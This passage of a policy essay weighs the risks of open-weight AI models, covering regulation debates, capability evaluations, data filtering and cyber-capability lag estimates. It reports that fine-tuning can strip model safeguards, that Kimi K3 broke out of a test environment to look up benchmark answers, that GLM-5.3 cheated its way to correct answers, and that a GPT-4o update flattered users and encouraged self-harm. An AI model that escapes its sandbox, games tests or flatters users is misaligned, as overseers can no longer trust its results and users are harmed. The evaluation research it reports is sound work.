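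Andreessen himself seems to have recognized part of the difficulty. According to TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025), he said in an August 2025 interview that models with open weights but secret training data create a global audit problem, and predicted that developers would come under pressure to publish the data as well. Publishing it would give outside reviewers more to examine, but it still wouldn't explain how a model works.

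### China and the dispute with Khosla

Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants AI for authoritarian control and plans to spread that system abroad. In his view, regulation would slow the West down, so the West should build as fast as it can. This argument is harder to apply to open source because, as Ben Thompson had pointed out to him, Chinese laboratories can download American open models too.

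In March 2024, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and one of OpenAI's earliest investors, asked Andreessen whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission, and Khosla was defending the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen answered that American AI laboratories were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and that OpenAI must therefore be "immediately nationalized" (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*). He later made clear that he didn't want the government to intervene. He was mocking Khosla's comparison, because nobody who really thought AI was like the atomic bomb would leave it with a private company that spies could easily rob. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work.

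The joke is a fair criticism of people who invoke the Manhattan Project but wouldn't accept government security, but it doesn't show that publishing is harmless. If spies can get into the laboratories, one remedy is better security. Theft also takes effort, may fail, and gives the secret to one government, whereas publication gives it to every government and criminal group at once. Both men also had money at stake, Khosla in OpenAI and Andreessen in the startups that compete with it or build on open models.

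By 2026 the argument had changed, because Chinese laboratories were publishing strong open models. Lambert and Xu warned that restrictions on open source would push the rest of the world to adopt these models. American companies in coding and law were already building on them. Washington had also just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, which gave foreign companies a reason to prefer models they could keep on their own computers.

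This reply is better than the one about espionage, but it supports a narrower policy than Andreessen's. It is a good reason not to hold back American open models that are no more dangerous than the Chinese ones already in circulation, but a poor reason to release a much more capable model, which would give Chinese laboratories something they didn't have. Amodei thought the main danger lay outside the dispute over weights, since the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret for the army and the security services. He gave priority to chips because publishing or withholding American weights would do little about that danger.

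### Between exemption and ban

Many people in this dispute take a position between a full exemption and a ban. One group would regulate how AI is used. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also runs a venture fund, compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that lawmakers should regulate the applications and leave the technology alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists without an investor's stake, reached a similar view. They pointed out that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a malicious link. They wanted defences placed where the attack happens, such as in email filters, instead of relying on the model to refuse.

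Use-based regulation suits banks, hospitals and employers because regulators can find them and they have something to lose. A rule against discriminatory lending, for example, can apply to a bank whether its model is open or closed. But use-based regulation, like the criminal law Andreessen relies on, is weak against users who are anonymous, abroad or willing to die.

Others would add conditions on release, but only for the most capable models. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported SB 1047, which set its threshold by computing power and cost, and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Amodei's proposal depends on what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure, and a developer can know before training whether the rule will apply, but a distilled model may be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Capability tests measure the danger more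 directly, but they come after the developer has paid for training, and the testers have to guess what other people's fine-tuning will bring out later. Amodei mentioned that modular training strategies, which AE Studio and Anthropic have been researching, might make open release safer, and he wanted tests to settle whether open models are riskier at all.

A high threshold would leave students, universities and most startups with nearly everything Andreessen asked for. Some defenders of open source have taken positions compatible with one. Lambert and Xu accepted that open models with frontier capabilities may deserve monitoring, and the July signatories accepted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The signatories and Amodei could still disagree over the word "demonstrated". Suppose an unreleased model helps government testers plan the production of a dangerous virus. It has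 harmed nobody yet, so a strict reading of the letter could still allow the developer to publish it. Amodei wants the government to run that test before the weights are released, while the result can still affect the decision to publish.

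## What tests and released models show

A pre-release safety test of the kind Amodei wants needs a baseline to compare the model with. The usual measure is marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on marginal risk. The measure suits the dispute over Andreessen's exemption because a barrier can prevent only the harm that a release would have added.

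Nobody can observe what happens both with and without a model's release, so researchers mostly compare what models can do and then guess at the harm. The answer also depends on the baseline. If ten open models come out in turn, each slightly better at hacking than the last, each adds little to what its predecessor allowed, but the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything available at the start. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warned of this problem with their own method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

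### Safeguards and the worst case

The studies agree most about safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so a developer can at best make this expensive. OpenAI's own researchers cut the refusal rate of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. The American and British AI institutes reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

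Casper and colleagues used two OpenAI releases from 2025 to illustrate that open models cannot be recalled. When outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

These findings show that a determined user can remove the safeguards, but they don't show what the user would gain. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three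 Chinese open models.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It never beat o3 in hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

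OpenAI tested its model more harshly than most developers do, though it was also judging a product it wanted to release. The comparison with the Chinese models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers gave those models no equivalent training. But they also used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a well-prepared attacker might have gained more from gpt-oss. The bigger limitation is age. Evidence that one open model added little in August 2025 is of almost no use in judging Kimi K3, which came out a year later and can do much more.

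### Leaving dangerous material out

If users can remove safeguards added at the end of training, developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small models from scratch, some without texts on biology that could help make weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did badly on questions about such biology but as well as the unfiltered models on everything else. These results held through 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

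The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. They also had only 6.9 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so it isn't certain that the method would work as well on a frontier model.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved the biology text from several sources when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The filtering may have had little effect because about half of the text remained. Casper and colleagues thought filtering works best on whole fields of science. They left open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

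Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best test of that question so far. Maier (2026) explained in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise during training and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises. Moonshot removed both for the open release, then compared the released model with a version trained with them. Each task in its private test gave the model the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, a hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained with the security material and exercises succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81%.

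Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the older Kimi K3 succeeded only 33.3% of the time, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and the cuts presumably couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot ran the test itself, which is a reason for caution about the 81% success rate, but the comparison is more reliable because Moonshot gave both versions the same test.

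Moonshot explicitly considered marginal risk. It did not want an open model to advance what AI can do in hacking, and it argued that K3.1 Pro still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. This somewhat supports Andreessen's view that engineers test and contain risks even without regulation, although Moonshot did little to contain them here.

### A trial with 153 novices

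Test scores may exaggerate how much a model helps someone do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured this help directly in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

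Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also usually got further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

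This is the best evidence that AI's help with dangerous biology was modest in 2025. But only nine people finished, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect, and it did not study trained biologists. Its evidence about openness is also indirect, because all the models were closed. It measured roughly the most help that an open model of the same ability could have given beyond internet access. Closed models have since moved well beyond that level, and open models have passed it too if they generally lag closed ones by four to eight months, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates.

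### How far behind open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

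The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one simulation, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

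Later estimates of how far open models trail closed ones disagree. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. But K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reported that in tests by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model came only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a limited group. Both results could be right if Vals' tasks were easy enough for the DeepSeek model and Daybreak to do well.

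Some scores also need checking. Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reported that this open model took control of all 11 vulnerable targets in a security company's test for a total of $4.65, but followed the planned route in only six cases. An unplanned route works just as well for an attacker. Looking up the answers, however, inflates the score without adding skill. Constantin noted that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, described a similar problem with Zhipu's model.

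### A worked example: April to November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. A lag of four to seven months would put open models at the same level between August and November 2026. The older lag of six to ten months would have given defenders until between October 2026 and February 2027.

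This calculation assumes that the lag stays the same after a sudden jump, but AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether it would. It also assumes that defenders could start work in April, though only those with access to the model could. Finally, it assumes that models with equal test scores are equally dangerous.

Whether an open model caught up depends on the standard. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The open model Kimi K3 had also completed it by late July, before the predicted window opened, but only once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also tested K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 didn't gain full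 control through any of them, while the leading models did so through an average of 20.

K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on Moonshot's test, was available to download by November. That test was probably easier than the one with the Chrome flaws, because the older K3 gained full control in a third of Moonshot's tasks and in none of the Chrome ones. The new score therefore doesn't prove that K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was available by September, and counting back Barry's six or seven months gives March at the latest, which suggests that it hadn't quite matched Mythos Preview either. Open models had thus partly caught up by the end of the window, but the leading closed models had meanwhile moved further ahead. On 1 December AISI reported that, in every run they completed, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route in.

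AISI described the lag as a short window for defenders to prepare. Seven months helps a software company with a large security staff much more than it helps a few volunteers who maintain a free program in their spare time. Maier reported Moonshot's argument that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. But defenders who have to wait for an open model get it on the same day as attackers.

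### Misuse on record

The clearest record of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues noted that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tool for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Openness adds to the harm because nobody can filter the requests of a person running a private copy. The law already forbids such material, but prosecuting offenders doesn't take the models out of circulation. A high threshold like the one in SB 1047 probably wouldn't help, since image models far less advanced than those at the frontier can do this damage.

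Evidence about text models is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues found that people had altered thousands of them to disable their safeguards, and a few for openly malicious work. These counts don't measure how many people were harmed, and many users may just dislike refusals. Open models have also helped defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used open-weight models to help fight off a hacking attempt by OpenAI's closed models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

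People disagree about how much harm openness adds partly because they are comparing such different dangers. Someone who wants to make an abusive image needs little more than a computer and a model without safeguards. Making a virus also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which is why the novices with AI did no better at the complete task. Hacking is closer to making images, since the model can carry out much of the attack itself. A single figure for the marginal risk of open models would hide these differences.

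### Prices and access

Prices are less disputed. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that both models could solve every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the older Anthropic model cost $12.50. These were hacking tasks, so attackers as well as startups would save money.

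The savings may be smaller near the frontier. Kimi K3 cost only slightly less than the American models whose scores it approached, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Some open models also compete on quality. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Companies can also adapt open models and keep private data on their own systems, which Hedlin (2026) mentioned as reasons to choose them in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

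Open weights let researchers do work that they couldn't do with a closed model, even a cheap one. Casper and colleagues pointed out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. One of AISI's teams depends on access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues published models trained on filtered and unfiltered text so that others could study what the filtering changed.

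The evidence about students, whom Andreessen singled out, is much thinner. Lambert and Xu wrote that every student in America who learns to program relies on open source, but they were describing ordinary software, which runs on a cheap laptop. Even at half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion weights, Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, perhaps a hundred times what a student's laptop has. Students can download much smaller open models, or they can pay a company to run a large one, which is much like using a closed model.
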